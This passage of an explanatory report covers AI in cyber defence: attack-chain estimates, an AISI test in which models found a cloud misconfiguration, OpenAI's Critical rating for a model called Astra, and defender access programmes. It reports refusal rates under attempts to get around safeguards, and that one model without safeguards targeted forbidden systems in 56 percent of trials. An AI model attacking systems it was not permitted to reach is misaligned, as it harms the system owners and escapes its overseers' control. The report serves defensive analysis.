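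This advantage may not last, because developers and attackers can both work on the weaknesses. Monitoring for actions any intruder has to take, such as using an employee's account to reach systems the employee doesn't normally use, is a safer investment than monitoring for mistakes typical of a particular model.

### Choosing priorities and rehearsing

A defender can use measurements of the attack chain to decide which stage to strengthen. In Murray and colleagues' estimates for ransomware against small companies, highly capable AI raises attackers' chance of completing all stages from 6.4 to 14 percent. About three-quarters of that increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the first three stages: getting in, running harmful code and gaining wider access rights.

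The company can respond at other stages. Because the model multiplies the chances of success at each stage, the company could cancel the whole increase by cutting the success rate of lateral movement from 71 to about 33 percent, for example by separating the accounts office's computers from the rest of the network. The best choice depends on what each improvement costs. The estimates are too rough to use as targets, but they help a company compare its options.

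Cost measurements also reveal a weakness in defences that make an attack tedious but don't stop it. For example, the building supplier might use an old stock-control program so unusual that no criminal would spend weeks studying it. If AI does that work in an afternoon, the program's obscurity no longer protects it.

A rehearsal shows whether the plan works. Suppose testers give an AI agent access to one computer in a copy of the supplier's network, and it reaches the customer records in 50 minutes. If the security team takes 90 minutes to respond to the first alert, the supplier has to automate part of the response or slow the agent down by more than 40 minutes. Testers should repeat the exercise, since the same agent may fail in one run and succeed in the next. They also need to record which stages triggered an alert, because an agent that fails unnoticed could try again.

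### AISI's test of its own cloud systems

In July 2026 AISI described such an exercise in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for set-up mistakes in a separate copy of its research platform, which had the same defences but no real data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

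One model found a weakness that took five steps to exploit and would have let an ordinary user access other users' work. The model's tokens cost less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed the weakness. They have since fixed it.

The work took more staff time than these figures suggest. AISI tried three methods: having a model read the source code, letting an agent explore the system, and having a security researcher steer a model and approve each action. Reading the code was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But many of the reported flaws turned out to be harmless or deliberate design choices, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which were real problems. Reading the code therefore took more staff time than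 the other two methods, both of which found the five-step weakness.

The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to obtain login rights. Other organisations may get different results, since AISI has unusual expertise in AI and the agent began inside the system. But every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, so a defender may not need the most restricted models to benefit.

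### How developers use thresholds for release

AI developers use similar measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to models rated Critical, which can, without human help, exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company paused any work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, Astra became the first model to receive the rating, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

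Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

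These examples are strong evidence of skill, but the definition refers to unknown flaws in "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether success on a few was enough. AISI's Zero Energy results later gave the rating outside support.

OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but the rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before launch, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are sufficient. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The true chance should be lower because OpenAI also uses automatic filters and watches high-risk accounts.

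OpenAI's safeguards also have to cover a model that attacks without being asked. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards targeted forbidden systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra did so in none.

### Access for defenders

Safeguards also hinder defenders, because a request to test a flaw can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, into two tiers (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*). Daybreak Blue gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer hacking filters. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for confirming that a flaw is exploitable and for advanced research.

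GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 percent of requests for advanced security work, compared with 2 percent for the Daybreak Blue version and 1.5 percent for the ordinary model. Removing the outer filters in Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to how often the model responded, presumably because its training still led it to refuse.

OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had similarly given Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. Such programmes give defenders a head start only until attackers get a comparable model. OpenAI also lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into their security products, which may help organisations too small to join the programme.

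### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Chismon thinks attackers currently have the advantage. He cites the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker's agent can tell whether an exploit worked and try again if it did not. A defender's agent has no such clear signal, because a quiet network may still contain an unnoticed intruder. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken repair can take down the defender's own systems.

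This argument is strongest for responding to live attacks. It applies less to finding flaws, where defenders get as clear a signal as attackers do and can test their own systems openly, with access to the source code. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* notes that Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious flaws. In November Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's NCSC, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

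At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Defenders may have been keeping up, or attackers may not yet have fully used the new tools. Horne still warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

The time between finding a flaw and fixing it matters a great deal. A developer has to confirm the flaw and write a repair, and then every customer has to test and install it. Of these steps, AI most clearly speeds up finding the flaw. It can also write repairs, as BountyBench showed in 2025, but AISI's engineers still had to sort real problems from false ones. Even when a repair is ready, a customer may have to wait for a quiet weekend to restart an important system.

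Suppose a company can install 100 repairs a month, and AI raises the number it receives each month from 100 to 250. After six months, 900 repairs are waiting, and attackers can use each published one to find the flaw it fixes. If only 25 of the 250 fix dangerous flaws, the company can still install those on time, provided it can tell which they are. CISA lets agencies postpone low-risk repairs for this reason.

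In the long run, defenders have an advantage because a repair installed everywhere removes the flaw for every attacker. Developers who search their code with AI before releasing it may also ship fewer flaws. Large software companies with early access to the best models are likely to benefit first. If a small firm depends on an old internet-facing system that nobody maintains, repairs to other software won't protect it. The NCSC advises replacing such a system or taking it offline, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside.
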